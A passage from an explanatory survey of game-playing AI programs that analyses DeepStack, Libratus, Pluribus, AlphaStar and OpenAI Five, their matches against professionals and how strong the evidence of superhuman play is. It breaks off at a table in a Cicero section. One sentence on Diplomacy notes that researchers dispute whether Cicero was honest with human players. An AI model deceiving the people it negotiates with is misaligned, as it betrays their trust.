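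After its own action, DeepStack updates these lists by taking the opponent's new values from the strategy it has just calculated and adjusting its own range. For example, if it is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and it bets every strong hand and a third of the weak ones, the probability of a strong hand after a bet is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3), or 3/4. When a public card appears, DeepStack takes the values it calculated for that card and removes hands that are now impossible from its range. It changes nothing after the opponent's action, because the old values already limit what the opponent can gain with each hand, whatever the bet, so DeepStack doesn't need to round the bet size.

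At the start of a hand, 10^160 decision points remain, so solving to the end would take too long. Stopping early, as a chess program does, requires an estimate of each position's value, which in poker depends on each player's range (the hands they are likely to hold). DeepStack used neural networks to estimate the value of every possible hand for both players from their ranges, the pot size and the public cards. Moravčík and colleagues trained the main networks on 11 million random situations, which they had solved in advance. They did not use human games to train any of the networks.

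DeepStack looked only about four actions ahead, which reduced the problem to at most 10^17 decision points. Considering only a few bet sizes reduced it further to about 10^7, which a single graphics card could solve in under five seconds. Moravčík and colleagues prove that DeepStack comes as close as desired to an equilibrium if its value estimates are accurate enough and it runs enough iterations, but they concede that this guarantee doesn't hold when the program considers only a few bet sizes. The evidence that it played well therefore came from tests, including one that used a simplified best response to look for weaknesses and found none.

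### How strong were DeepStack's opponents?

The International Federation of Poker helped recruit the 33 professionals who played DeepStack online between 7 November and 12 December 2016. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands and could play up to four games at once. Prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars went to the three with the best luck-adjusted results among those who finished.

DeepStack won by a luck-adjusted 394 mbb/hand against the 11 players who completed their matches, compared with 486 overall. It beat ten of the 11 by a statistically significant margin. The other player, who did best, lost by an estimated 70 mbb/hand, with a margin of error of 119, so he may have been as good as DeepStack.

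Carnegie Mellon University wrote that DeepStack "has yet to be tested against top professional players", and its researchers Brown and Sandholm noted that DeepStack's opponents were not specialists in the two-player game. They added that DeepStack, unlike Libratus, had not been shown to beat the best earlier programs. They were rivals with a commercial interest, as part-owners of the company that held an exclusive licence to Libratus's technology, but the results support them. Two of the 11 finishers lost about 1,000 mbb/hand, significantly more than the 750 they would have lost by folding every time, which professionals at their best should not do. The prizes may also have been too small to hold the attention of players who had fallen behind.

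The study is good evidence that DeepStack was better than most of the people it played, but weak evidence of how it would have done against specialists. Moravčík and colleagues published every hand, so others can check the results. Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode for Libratus but withheld the program because people play this form of poker for money.

### The January 2017 match

Libratus played a total of 120,000 hands against Jimmy Chou, Dong Kim, Jason Les and Daniel McAulay at Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh from 11 to 30 January 2017. All four specialized in heads-up no-limit hold'em, and Brown and Sandholm describe them as top-10 players. Kim and Les had played Claudico two years earlier.

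The four players shared a prize fund of $200,000. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the other $120,000 was divided according to how much better each did than the worst of the four. This gave even a player far behind Libratus a reason to play carefully to the end. But the fund paid out in full whether or not the humans won, and a player's share depended on beating his colleagues rather than Libratus.

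The match used duplicate cards to reduce luck. While one professional played a deal against Libratus, another played the same deal with the hands swapped. Neither side could gain overall from being dealt better cards, although luck could still affect the betting.

Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, or 147 mbb/hand with a $100 big blind, and beat each of the four players individually. To give some intuition for the variance, Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that equal players would produce a result like this about twice in 10,000 matches. Their calculation treats the hands as independent, which is not quite right because both sides changed their play during the match. A rough check using the earlier spread of 13 big blinds per hand gives a similar answer. The standard error over 120,000 hands is about 38 mbb/hand, so the margin is nearly four standard errors.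 Les, quoted in Communications of the ACM, had thought "it would be a lot closer".

### Playing against an opponent who adapts

Chou told Spice and Allen (2017), in *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*, that the professionals shared notes every day and looked for weaknesses they could all exploit. Carnegie Mellon gave them records of the hands each night. The professionals lost on the first day but then almost drew level. According to *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017), they decided after the sixth day to re-raise on every hand. By the end of the ninth day, Libratus led by $459,154.

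Chou told Spice and Allen that the program was learning from the team, because any weakness they found was gone a day later. Libratus's win rate did rise, from about 93 mbb/hand over the first 49,240 hands to about 185 over the rest, but the difference is only a little more than one standard error, so luck could explain it. Nobody ran a version of Libratus without the self-improver against the same players, so the effect of the overnight repairs is unknown.

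The stronger evidence is that four specialists with records of the program's play could not find a way to beat it in 20 days. A lasting weakness they could exploit day after day would probably have shown up in the score, though Libratus may still have had weaknesses that nobody found.

The adaptation was also narrow and slow. The self-improver responded to new bet sizes, and the rules allowed only whole-dollar bets up to a fixed limit, so its developers knew in advance what kind of surprise to expect. Play ran from 11 in the morning until after eight in the evening, and Libratus made its repairs overnight, so a professional who found a weakness in the morning could use it all day. Sandholm said that the professionals became more aggressive early in the hand, presumably to avoid the later rounds, where the subgame solver was strongest. They were still playing a game for which Libratus had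 a strategy.

### What the matches held fixed

Several conditions made the problem easier for the programs or the results easier to interpret:

- There were only two players, and one's gain was the other's loss. Nobody could form an alliance against the program, and no weak third player could decide who won.
- Both players started every hand with 20,000 in chips, or 200 big blinds. In an ordinary cash game, a player's chips change from hand to hand, so a blueprint for one amount would not be enough.
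- The blinds stayed the same. In the Libratus match they were $50 and $100, according to No-Limit-AI (2017), the account its developers used to answer questions from the public. The chips were play money, so the humans risked none of their own. Les joked that superior opponents usually cost a player a lot of money.
- Both sides knew the deck, the order of play and every legal bet. The programs could calculate the odds of any deal exactly and never had to ask whether it was fair.
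- The four specialists had agreed to play 120,000 hands. In an ordinary game, a player who keeps losing to the same opponent can leave. DeepStack's opponents could do this more easily, and 22 of the 33 stopped before they had played 3,000 hands.

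## Six-player poker: Pluribus, 2019

DeepStack and Libratus each faced one opponent at a time, so a strategy close to an equilibrium protected them no matter who they played. That protection disappears with three or more players. Brown and Sandholm (2019) nevertheless reported in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that their next program, Pluribus, had beaten leading professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em.

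### What a third player changes

In the Lemonade Stand game, players simultaneously pick points on a ring, and each wants to be as far as possible from the others. With three players, every equilibrium has them evenly spaced, 120 degrees apart, but there are infinitely many such arrangements. Suppose Ann has in mind the arrangement at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and picks 0. Ben has in mind 30, 150 and 270 and picks 150. Cleo has in mind 60, 180 and 300 and picks 300. Each has played their part in an equilibrium, but Ann and Cleo are only 60 degrees apart. If Ann moved to 45 degrees, she would be 105 degrees from both rivals.

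Brown and Sandholm use this game to question whether an equilibrium strategy would be worth playing even if a program could calculate one. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem because strategies from two different equilibria still form an equilibrium together.

An equilibrium also protects players only against rivals who change strategy one at a time. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo each show heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them a dollar. If all three choose at random with equal odds, each averages zero and nobody can gain by changing alone. Now suppose Ben and Cleo secretly toss a coin before each round and both show the result. Ann matches them half the time and pays two dollars the other half, so she loses an average of a dollar a round, whatever strategy she uses.

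Ann can lose this way without an agreement between Ben and Cleo. If both happen to show heads every time, she loses the same dollar with her half-and-half mixture, although she could stop the losses by showing heads too. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, notes that opponents cannot collude in two-player poker.

Equilibria are also harder to compute with more than two players. No known method for finding equilibria in two-player games whose payoffs do not sum to zero stays fast as the games grow. Any such game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who makes no decisions and whose payoff cancels out the other two players' total, so a fast method for all three-player zero-sum games would solve the two-player games as well. The best method guaranteed to find an equilibrium with more than two players can handle only a handful of strategies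 per player.

Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for a program that consistently beats human opponents, including elite professionals, rather than for an equilibrium. They could find out whether they had succeeded only by having the program play matches.

### The blueprint

Pluribus computed its blueprint by playing against copies of itself, starting from random play and using no hands played by humans. The algorithm was a form of CFR that simulates one hand at a time and then updates one player's regrets.

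In ordinary CFR, early iterations, when the strategy is still close to random, count as much as later ones. Pluribus began with a weighted form called Linear CFR, in which iteration t has a weight of t. After 100 iterations, the first one accounts for 1/100 of the total in ordinary CFR but only 1/5,050 in Linear CFR, because 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050. In two-player tests, this made the algorithm about three times as fast. Pluribus stopped using the weighting after 400 minutes, because the extra multiplications then took more time than they saved.

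The blueprint was coarse, sorting hands into only 200 groups in each betting round after the first, while Libratus had used 1.25 million groups in the last round alone. Computing it took eight days on a 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours, and less than 512 GB of memory. Brown and Sandholm estimate that this would have cost about $144 at the cheapest cloud-computing rates, not counting the cost of developing and testing the program. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) puts the computation for Libratus's strategies at around 15 million core-hours, more than a thousand times as much.

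Pluribus learned some of the professionals' habits through self-play, but not others. It tried just calling the big blind at the start of a hand, which good players avoid, and gradually gave this up except when it was the small blind. But it often made a "donk bet", calling in one round and then opening the betting in the next, which professionals usually consider a mistake.

### Searching part of the way

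Pluribus mostly followed the blueprint in the first betting round and computed a new strategy for the current situation from the second round on. Libratus had always searched to the end of the hand, but each extra player multiplies the number of ways a hand can continue. When more than two players reached the second round, Pluribus's search went no further than the start of the third round or the second raise, whichever came first. Brown and Sandholm estimate that stopping early reduced the computing resources needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

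A program that stops its search early needs a value for each position where it stops, and using a single fixed value can lead it to play badly. Suppose Ann secretly picks rock, paper or scissors, and then Ben picks. A program that plays for Ann and looks one move ahead might assume that Ben will choose each option a third of the time. All three of Ann's choices are then worth zero on average, so the program could decide to play rock every time, but Ben would soon switch to paper and win.

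Pluribus dealt with this by letting every player in its calculation, itself included, choose among four ways to play the rest of the hand. One was the blueprint. Each of the other three multiplied the blueprint's probability of one action (folding, calling or raising) by five, then rescaled the probabilities to add up to one. For example, if the blueprint folds a fifth of the time, calls three fifths and raises a fifth, the version that favours folding folds five ninths of the time, calls three ninths and raises one ninth. If Pluribus's plan contained too many bluffs, the simulated opponents could switch to the version that calls more, so the solver would look for a better-balanced plan. In an earlier two-player program, only the opponent had this choice, which made the program too defensive.

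The solver also needs probabilities for the cards the other players hold. Pluribus began each hand by treating all 1,326 two-card combinations as equally likely, then updated the probabilities assuming that its opponents played as it would have. This method, called unsafe subgame solving, can make a strategy much more exploitable, even with two players. Brown and Sandholm used it because it usually wins more in practice and is about four times as fast. To reduce the risk, Pluribus always solved again from the start of the current betting round, which allowed for opponents having changed strategy since then.

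In *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, Li and Huang (2026) measured the effect of the missing guarantee in small games by calculating the most that any one player could gain by switching to a best response. Solving part of the game again without a safeguard raised this figure noticeably in 80% of cases in three-player Kuhn poker and 12% in three-player Leduc hold'em. Adding the imaginary payoffs that make subgame solving safe with two players reduced those shares to 29% and 2%.

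The payments do not fully work because chips can move between opponents. In one of Li and Huang's examples, a player switches to an action that moves a chip from one opponent to the other and leaves the player's own winnings unchanged. The opponent who lost the chip cannot earn more than before, so the usual check does not detect a problem there, but that opponent now has a reason to change strategy.

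Li and Huang's remedy is to calculate a best response for each opponent after every solve, and to return to the blueprint if the new strategy might be too exploitable. In their tests this stopped every harmful change, and in Leduc hold'em it still accepted 86% of the changes that used the imaginary payments. Their games have only a few cards, so these percentages are weak evidence about Texas hold'em. The guarantee also covers only one player changing strategy alone, so it would not protect Ann if Ben and Cleo both changed theirs.

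### The matches against professionals

In the main experiment, five professionals at a time played online against one copy of Pluribus, for 10,000 hands over 12 days. They came from a group of thirteen, each with more than $1 million in poker winnings. Every player started each hand with 100 big blinds. The professionals used fixed aliases, so they could learn each other's habits, and they knew which player was the program. They had no time limit. Facebook paid them between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand, depending on their luck-adjusted results, from a fund of $50,000. Pluribus ran on two ordinary processors with 28 cores in total and took about 20 seconds a hand when it played against itself.

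In the other experiment, each professional played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm report results for two players: Darren Elias, who holds the record for World Poker Tour titles, and Chris Ferguson, who co-wrote the analysis of bluffing in the first section. Each received $2,000, and the one who did better received another $2,000. To reduce the effect of luck, another copy of Pluribus replayed each hand from the human's seat for comparison. Facebook AI (2019) added results for a third player, Linus Loeliger, who finished after the paper was complete. Many consider him the best in the world at six-player cash games.

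The table gives the results after the AIVAT correction for luck. In the last three rows, the margin is the human's average loss.

| Opponent | Hands | Pluribus's margin, mbb/hand | Standard error | Margin in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 1.9 |
| Darren Elias | 5,000 | 40 | 22 | 1.8 |
| Chris Ferguson | 5,000 | 25 | 20 | 1.2 |
| Linus Loeliger | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |

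### Was Pluribus superhuman?

Facebook AI's claim that Pluribus "won decisively" is too strong for the main experiment, where the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/hand. Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test of whether Pluribus did better than break even, and found a p-value of 0.028. A two-sided test would double that to 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The one-sided test is reasonable because the claim was only that Pluribus would win, but the margin is much less certain than Libratus's, which was nearly four standard errors above zero.

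A few hands could still move the average. The professionals played 13 more hands than planned, and Brown and Sandholm excluded the extra hands from the result. Including them would have raised Pluribus's margin from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb/hand.

A profit at a six-player table is also weaker evidence than a win against a single opponent, because a player can take chips from the weakest opponents while someone else wins more. The experiment cannot rule this out, because the full AIVAT correction does not work for the human players. With a simpler correction, the professional who played the most hands won 142 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 86. Brown and Sandholm say the data support no meaningful conclusion about any individual.

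Loeliger's match comes closest to testing Pluribus against the best human player, and it was nearly a tie. *SpinGPT* (2025), a paper on a poker-playing language model, also describes one top professional as finishing roughly even with Pluribus. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a win of 15 mbb/hand for Loeliger to a loss of 25. Even with his result included, the three single players lost an average of 23 mbb/hand, with a standard error of about 10.

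There is good evidence that Pluribus played better than the average player in a strong group of professionals, but only weak evidence that it played better than the best of them. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist who did not take part in the study, called it "certainly a notable milestone" in Scientific American's *Humans Fold*.

The players' impressions are mixed. In the forum thread *Pluribus*, gwern quotes a press report in which Elias said that an early version had holes and tended to bluff too often. The researchers modified and retrained it after suggestions from him and other players, and he later said that "you couldn't find any holes". So humans helped find Pluribus's faults, even though it didn't learn from hands played by humans. Another commenter in the thread reported that one participant still thought the program had holes.

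### No adaptation and no alliances

Pluribus calculated a fresh response to each unusual bet, but it did not learn about the people it was playing. If a professional had bluffed in every hand for a week, Pluribus would have treated the next bet as it treated the first. This made it hard to trick, but it gave up any extra profit from opponents with obvious faults. *Playing the Player* (2025) similarly criticises Libratus as built for defensive play and not for exploiting the weaker players found in most games.

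The professionals could adapt over the 12 days, but Pluribus's results stayed fairly steady. Brown and Sandholm take this as a sign that nobody found a weakness to exploit. However, no professional played more than 9,121 hands in the main experiment, while each of Libratus's opponents played 30,000 and had records of the play every night.

Six-player hold'em is also a weaker test of multiplayer play than its name suggests. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Reasoning* that most players fold in the first betting round, so a large share of hands continue with only two. They built a program called Solly for a small version of Liar's Poker, a game of bidding on hidden digits in which everyone stays involved until the end. Against two experienced players at a time, Solly won an average of 0.17 units a hand over 100 hands, with a standard error of 0.15, which is too uncertain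 to show that it was better.

The rules of the Pluribus match also barred the professionals from colluding, as poker's rules do anyway, and the organisers asked them not to find out who the other participants were or mention the experiment while it was running. They had no financial reason to cooperate either, because they divided a fixed fund according to their individual results, and taking chips from Pluribus together would not have increased the total. In the other experiment, the five copies of Pluribus could not team up against the human, because they did not know who their opponents were and never changed strategy.

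Facebook AI conceded that poker gives players little chance to communicate or collude, and that self-play can fail even in very simple coordination games. It still suggested that the methods might suit fraud prevention and cybersecurity, where it assumed communication and collusion are also limited. That assumption is doubtful for fraud, since people who commit it often work in groups.

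## Real-time games under fog of war: AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, 2018–2019

Poker players take turns and choose from only a few kinds of action, whereas players in a real-time game all act at once and play is continuous. In 2018 and 2019, two programs reached a professional standard at real-time games, though both also lost to humans. DeepMind, Google's AI company, built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, and OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2.

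### What real-time games add to poker

In the usual competitive form of StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources for buildings, fighting units and research. Each player commands one of three armies, called races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg). A player who loses every building loses the game. In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy the main building in the other team's base, and each player controls one hero.

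Both games have fog of war, so players see only what is near their own units and buildings. A StarCraft player can scout by sending a unit to look at the enemy's base, whereas a poker player has to wait for the rules to reveal a card. Scouting takes attention, and the player may lose the unit.

The hidden information is also harder to describe than in poker, where everyone knows the possible hands and the odds of the deal. A hidden StarCraft army results from thousands of the opponent's earlier choices, so the rules don't set its odds. There are far too many possible armies for the poker methods to list. Nobody can compute a strategy's exploitability either.

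These games are also much larger in scale. AlphaStar has about 10^26 possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions in a ten-minute game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts a typical 45-minute game at about 20,000 decisions for each hero, with 8,000 to 80,000 actions to choose from each time. A chess game lasts about 80 moves, with about 35 options for each.

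### Imitation, then reinforcement learning

AlphaStar started by copying humans, whereas Pluribus started from random play. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues give an example of why in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the Nature paper on the final version. If a program that has learned to fight with ground units tries aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so trial and error pushes it back to ground units. It would have to stumble on a precise sequence of thousands of steps to find out that aircraft can work.

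AlphaStar's developers collected 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% and trained a neural network to predict each human action from what that player had seen so far. They usually also gave the network a summary of the player's strategy, such as the first 20 buildings and units, so that it learned many different openings. They then trained it further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. The resulting network ranked above 84% of human players.

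The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. AlphaStar played against other versions of itself and scored 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. One part of the system predicted the final score from each position. The algorithm made an action more likely if play after it went better than predicted, and less likely if it went worse.

During training, the predictor could also see the opponent's side of the game, which made learning much more reliable. This did not let AlphaStar cheat, because the predictor was not used in real matches. In a simplified test against a fixed set of opponents, an agent trained this way won 82% of its games, compared with 22% for one whose predictor saw only the agent's own side.

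Human games continued to guide the training. AlphaStar was penalized when its choices moved away from the imitator's, and in some games it was rewarded for following a human opening. Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of human data on a rating scale where a bot that never acts scores 0 and StarCraft's "very easy" built-in bot scores 418. An agent trained without human data scored 149, imitation alone scored 936, and the full method scored 1,540. So AlphaStar is not evidence that a program can learn StarCraft strategy without human games, as CFR programs did in poker.

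### Rock, paper, scissors and the league

No single StarCraft strategy beats all the others, so in self-play, an agent that trains only against its latest version can cycle through strategies without improving overall. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that starts with rock would learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, beating its previous version each time.

One remedy is to train the agent against all its earlier versions equally often, a method called fictitious self-play. In two-player zero-sum games, the method approaches a Nash equilibrium, much as averaging does in CFR. But the agent wastes many games on opponents it always beats, and a rare, strong counter-strategy has little effect on the average.

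AlphaStar chose opponents by win rate. If x is the agent's chance of beating a past version, that version gets a weight of

(1 − x)^p

where a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Take p = 2 and three past versions that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, so the agent plays about 1%, 23% and 76% of its games against them.

This counters cycles because an agent that forgets how to beat an old opponent soon meets it again. An agent that has drifted to paper loses to the old scissors version and has to play it until it finds an answer. The problem is less severe in StarCraft than in rock-paper-scissors, since a player who scouts can see which strategy is coming and respond. In simplified tests, a mixture of win-rate selection and plain self-play was rated 1,540, almost the same as plain self-play at 1,519. But the plain self-play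 agent won only 46% of its games against the past version it found hardest to beat, compared with 71% for the mixture.

The developers then built a league of 12 learning agents, which regularly saved frozen copies of themselves as future opponents:

- **Main agents**, one for each race, tried to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against the latest main agents and 50% against past players chosen by win rate. The other 15% went to old opponents they could no longer beat and to past main exploiters.
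- **Main exploiters**, one for each race, trained only against the main agents and looked for their weaknesses. When an exploiter won more than 70% of its games against all three, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy and the exploiter started again from the imitator.
- **League exploiters**, two for each race, looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

An exploiter is a rough, learned version of a best response and does not have to be a good all-round player. The main agents improve by learning to withstand it. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating in the simplified tests from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

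The league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles among them that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents alone. This is good evidence that the main agents were not cycling through the same strategies, but weaker evidence of how they would fare against human strategies that no exploiter found.

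### The matches against TLO and MaNa

In December 2018, DeepMind tested a preliminary version of AlphaStar against two professionals, Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), and it beat each of them 5–0. DeepMind kept the results secret until 24 January 2019, according to the timeline in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019).

Luck doesn't explain ten wins in a row, but the conditions favoured the program. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on one map. TLO normally plays Zerg, though MaNa specialises in Protoss, and DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, ranks him among the ten strongest Protoss players. DeepMind also used a different agent for each game, so neither player could use what he learned about one opponent in the next game.

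This version of AlphaStar also did not need to move a camera. It received information about every visible unit at once, while a human sees one part of the map in detail at a time and has to choose where to look. On the day of the announcement, MaNa played a live game against a new version that had to move a camera as humans do. AlphaStar took an early lead, as PCGamesN reported, but MaNa won. DeepMind had trained the new version for only seven days, and one game is too few to show that the camera caused the loss.

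DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicking. It noted that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. These averages are misleading. Five days later, DeepMind added that TLO's keyboard technique had inflated his figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. A few seconds of fast, accurate orders can decide a battle, even if the program is slow the rest of the time.

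Many observers thought AlphaStar had won because it controlled its units with a speed and accuracy no human could match. Korzekwa judged this "mostly correct" but warned that the comparison with humans is harder than it looks. Young's *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II* called the program remarkable but objected to DeepMind's suggestion that it played with human-like limits.

### The public ladder

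DeepMind tightened the limits for the final version. AlphaStar had to view the map through a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It took about 110 milliseconds to process what it saw and waited another 370 on average before looking again. TLO advised on these limits and became a co-author of the paper, so his approval of them is informed but not independent.

This version played anonymously on Battle.net, the official online service, against people who had agreed to take part. Blizzard, the game's publisher, rates players there with a number similar to a chess rating. The table lists AlphaStar's rating with each race, and the speeds of AlphaStar and human players in actions per minute. Peak speed is the 99.9th percentile.

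| Race | AlphaStar's rating | Average speed, AlphaStar / humans | Peak speed, AlphaStar / humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 205 / 234 | 537 / 907 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 200 / 260 | 554 / 789 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 259 / 317 | 823 / 1,663 |

All three ratings are in Grandmaster, the highest league, and above those of 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Each is based on only 30 games. In Blizzard's formula, the chance of winning depends on the rating gap divided by 568, which gives a standard error of at least 130 points after 30 games. Even with that error, AlphaStar was far better than most players, but comparisons near the top are imprecise.

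### Speed and inference

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster on the ladder without superhuman speed. Its average and peak speeds were both below those of humans, although it probably wasted fewer actions. Vinyals and colleagues found that lowering AlphaStar's action limit made it significantly weaker, and that the camera restriction cut the win rate against a built-in bot from 96% to 87% for a version trained to imitate humans. Raising the action limit also made AlphaStar weaker, perhaps because it then spent its training on refining battles and learned fewer strategies.

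It is much harder to tell how much AlphaStar's wins depended on working out what it could not see. DeepStack calculated with probabilities for hidden hands, whereas AlphaStar has only a network with a memory of what it has seen, so any inference about hidden units is implicit in its choice of actions. A direct test would let one copy play with the fog lifted and measure how much more often it won. Vinyals and colleagues report no such test. The 82% and 22% figures above concern what the predictor saw during training, so they don't show how much inference helped AlphaStar win.

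The remaining evidence is the opinion of professional players. TLO, quoted in DeepMind's October 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, praised the program's precise control and its judgement of when to fight or retreat, which requires some estimate of the enemy's strength. The early 10–0 score therefore probably came in good part from control, and the Grandmaster ratings also show real strategic skill, but nobody has measured how much of this success came from reasoning about hidden information.

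### Was AlphaStar superhuman?

AlphaStar falls short of the first section's standard for superhuman play, which requires beating the best humans under stated conditions, though people often call it superhuman and Korzekwa (2020) dates superhuman StarCraft play to 2018. The 2018 version beat one leading player, but without a camera restriction or strict limits on speed. The 2019 version played under those limits but faced whichever opponents the ladder matched it with.

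TLO's rating was about 6,336, slightly above AlphaStar's best and about 500 points above its Zerg rating. Blizzard's formula gives the Zerg agent only about a 19% chance of beating him. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* describes AlphaStar as beating "all but the very best humans", which fits the evidence better.

Gwern argued after the first matches that people make too much of the difference between a strong professional and the best one, because reaching human level takes far more work than going a little beyond it. That is a reasonable forecast of what more training would have done, but it can't replace a match against a top player. The closest thing to such a match took place at Blizzard's convention in November 2019, where fans reported that AlphaStar beat Joona "Serral" Sotala, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one,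 with both sides playing Zerg. The games were informal, and a player evenly matched with Serral would do at least that well almost one time in five.

The ladder games also could not show how AlphaStar would do against someone who played it repeatedly, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge. MaNa said in October that he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

Researchers at the Chinese company inspir.ai later reported that their program, StarCraft Commander, had beaten top professionals at a live event after training with far less computation than AlphaStar. That is a stronger claim about the level of the opponents, but it covers only one event. As of 2026, no StarCraft program appears to have played the world's best over a long series under agreed limits, as Libratus did in poker.

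### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five controlled its five heroes with five copies of one neural network. It learned almost entirely through self-play over ten months, without imitating human games. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions. Each time a past version lost, it became less likely to be chosen as an opponent. This resembles AlphaStar's selection of opponents by win rate, but OpenAI Five had no exploiters.

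The result of a 45-minute game is weak evidence of whether any one of its 20,000 decisions was good, so the developers also rewarded useful steps such as earning gold and destroying buildings. They subtracted the other team's average reward to keep the game zero-sum. Early in training, each hero kept most of the reward it earned, which made it easier to learn which actions had helped. Later the team shared all rewards equally.

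OpenAI Five played a simplified version of Dota 2. It could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, neither side could use items that let a player control several units, and fixed scripts chose what the program bought. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for humans in laboratory tests, and it saw all the available information at once, while humans had to click around the map.

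OpenAI (2018) reported that in August 2018 the program won a match against a team of strong players, four of them former professionals, but lost the third game after the audience picked its heroes. Later that month it lost both its games against professionals at The International, Dota 2's world championship, each of which lasted more than 45 minutes. At that stage it relied on large early fights and had no good way to recover if they failed.

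On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Two games are weak evidence, since an evenly matched team would win both one time in four. But since October OpenAI Five had also won all ten of its private games against three other professional teams, so there is a fairly strong case that it was at least as good as professionals in this restricted game.

The restrictions may have helped OpenAI Five before play began. The program estimated its chance of winning from the heroes on each side, and with only 17 heroes it could do this for all 4,900,896 possible line-ups. After OG picked its first hero, the estimate rose from 52.8% to 65.1%. OG's players had spent their careers choosing from the full set of heroes. OpenAI Five was still far from unbeatable. A new version, which Berner and colleagues trained in two months, beat it in more than 98% of games.

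### The teams that kept winning

In an interview after the match, quoted by Irpan (2019), OG's Johan Sundstein (N0tail) said his team would surely win one game in five and would start winning more often if they played ten. OpenAI did not hold such a rematch, but it let the public play against the program from 18 to 21 April.

OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of those wins, the human players abandoned the game, sometimes before it properly began. Excluding those games, the program won 99.0%. Of the 3,193 teams that played it, 29 beat it, for a total of 42 losses. ONE Esports reported that the first to win was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand.

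One team beat OpenAI Five ten times, and three others won three in a row, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). The team with ten wins used split-pushing every time, meaning that its players attacked buildings in different parts of the map and avoided large fights. Berner and colleagues noted that OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, so avoiding them was a sensible plan to try.

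WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* explains that the program did not learn during the event. A method that worked once could therefore work again. Libratus, by contrast, had repaired gaps in its strategy at night. OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate measures how it did against visitors in general, most of whom played it only a few times, and is little evidence of how it would have done against a team that had found its weakness.

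## Diplomacy and negotiation: Cicero, 2019–2026

In the board game Diplomacy, a program has to cooperate with people who are also its rivals, whereas OpenAI Five's heroes were copies of one network working for the same side. Meta's program Cicero played as well as strong human players in 2022, and researchers still disagree about how it won and whether it was honest.

### The rules that matter

Each of the seven players commands a European power on the eve of the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Of the 75 provinces on the map, 34 contain a supply centre. Players start with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each, and a player who controls 18 centres wins.

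Every turn begins with a period when any two players can talk privately. All the players then write secret orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its ground, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support. Players usually need a neighbour's help to gain territory, but the rules do not enforce promises.

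Diplomacy has no dice or cards. The hidden information is what the other players have ordered this turn and what they have told each other.

Many games end in a draw or at a time limit. Under a common scoring system, each player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of all players' squares. If three players survive with 16, 10 and 8 centres, the squares are 256, 100 and 64, and the scores are 61%, 24% and 15%. Seven equally skilled players would average 14.3% each.

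Most early research used a variant called no-press Diplomacy, in which players cannot talk and can signal only through their moves. In 2019 a program called DipNet, which learned to imitate recorded human games, beat all earlier no-press programs by a wide margin.

### Why self-play was not enough

A Diplomacy player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders in a turn. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, showed that a program could cope with this number without human games. Their program, DORA, started from random play and improved by playing itself. In a two-player version, France against Austria, it scored an average of 78% over 26 games against top human players, after a correction for luck. (A program trained specifically to exploit DORA still beat it about 90% of the time.)

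The results were different in the seven-player game. The table shows how one copy of a program scored against six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier program trained on human games, and "DORA, second run" is DORA trained again from a different random start.

| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
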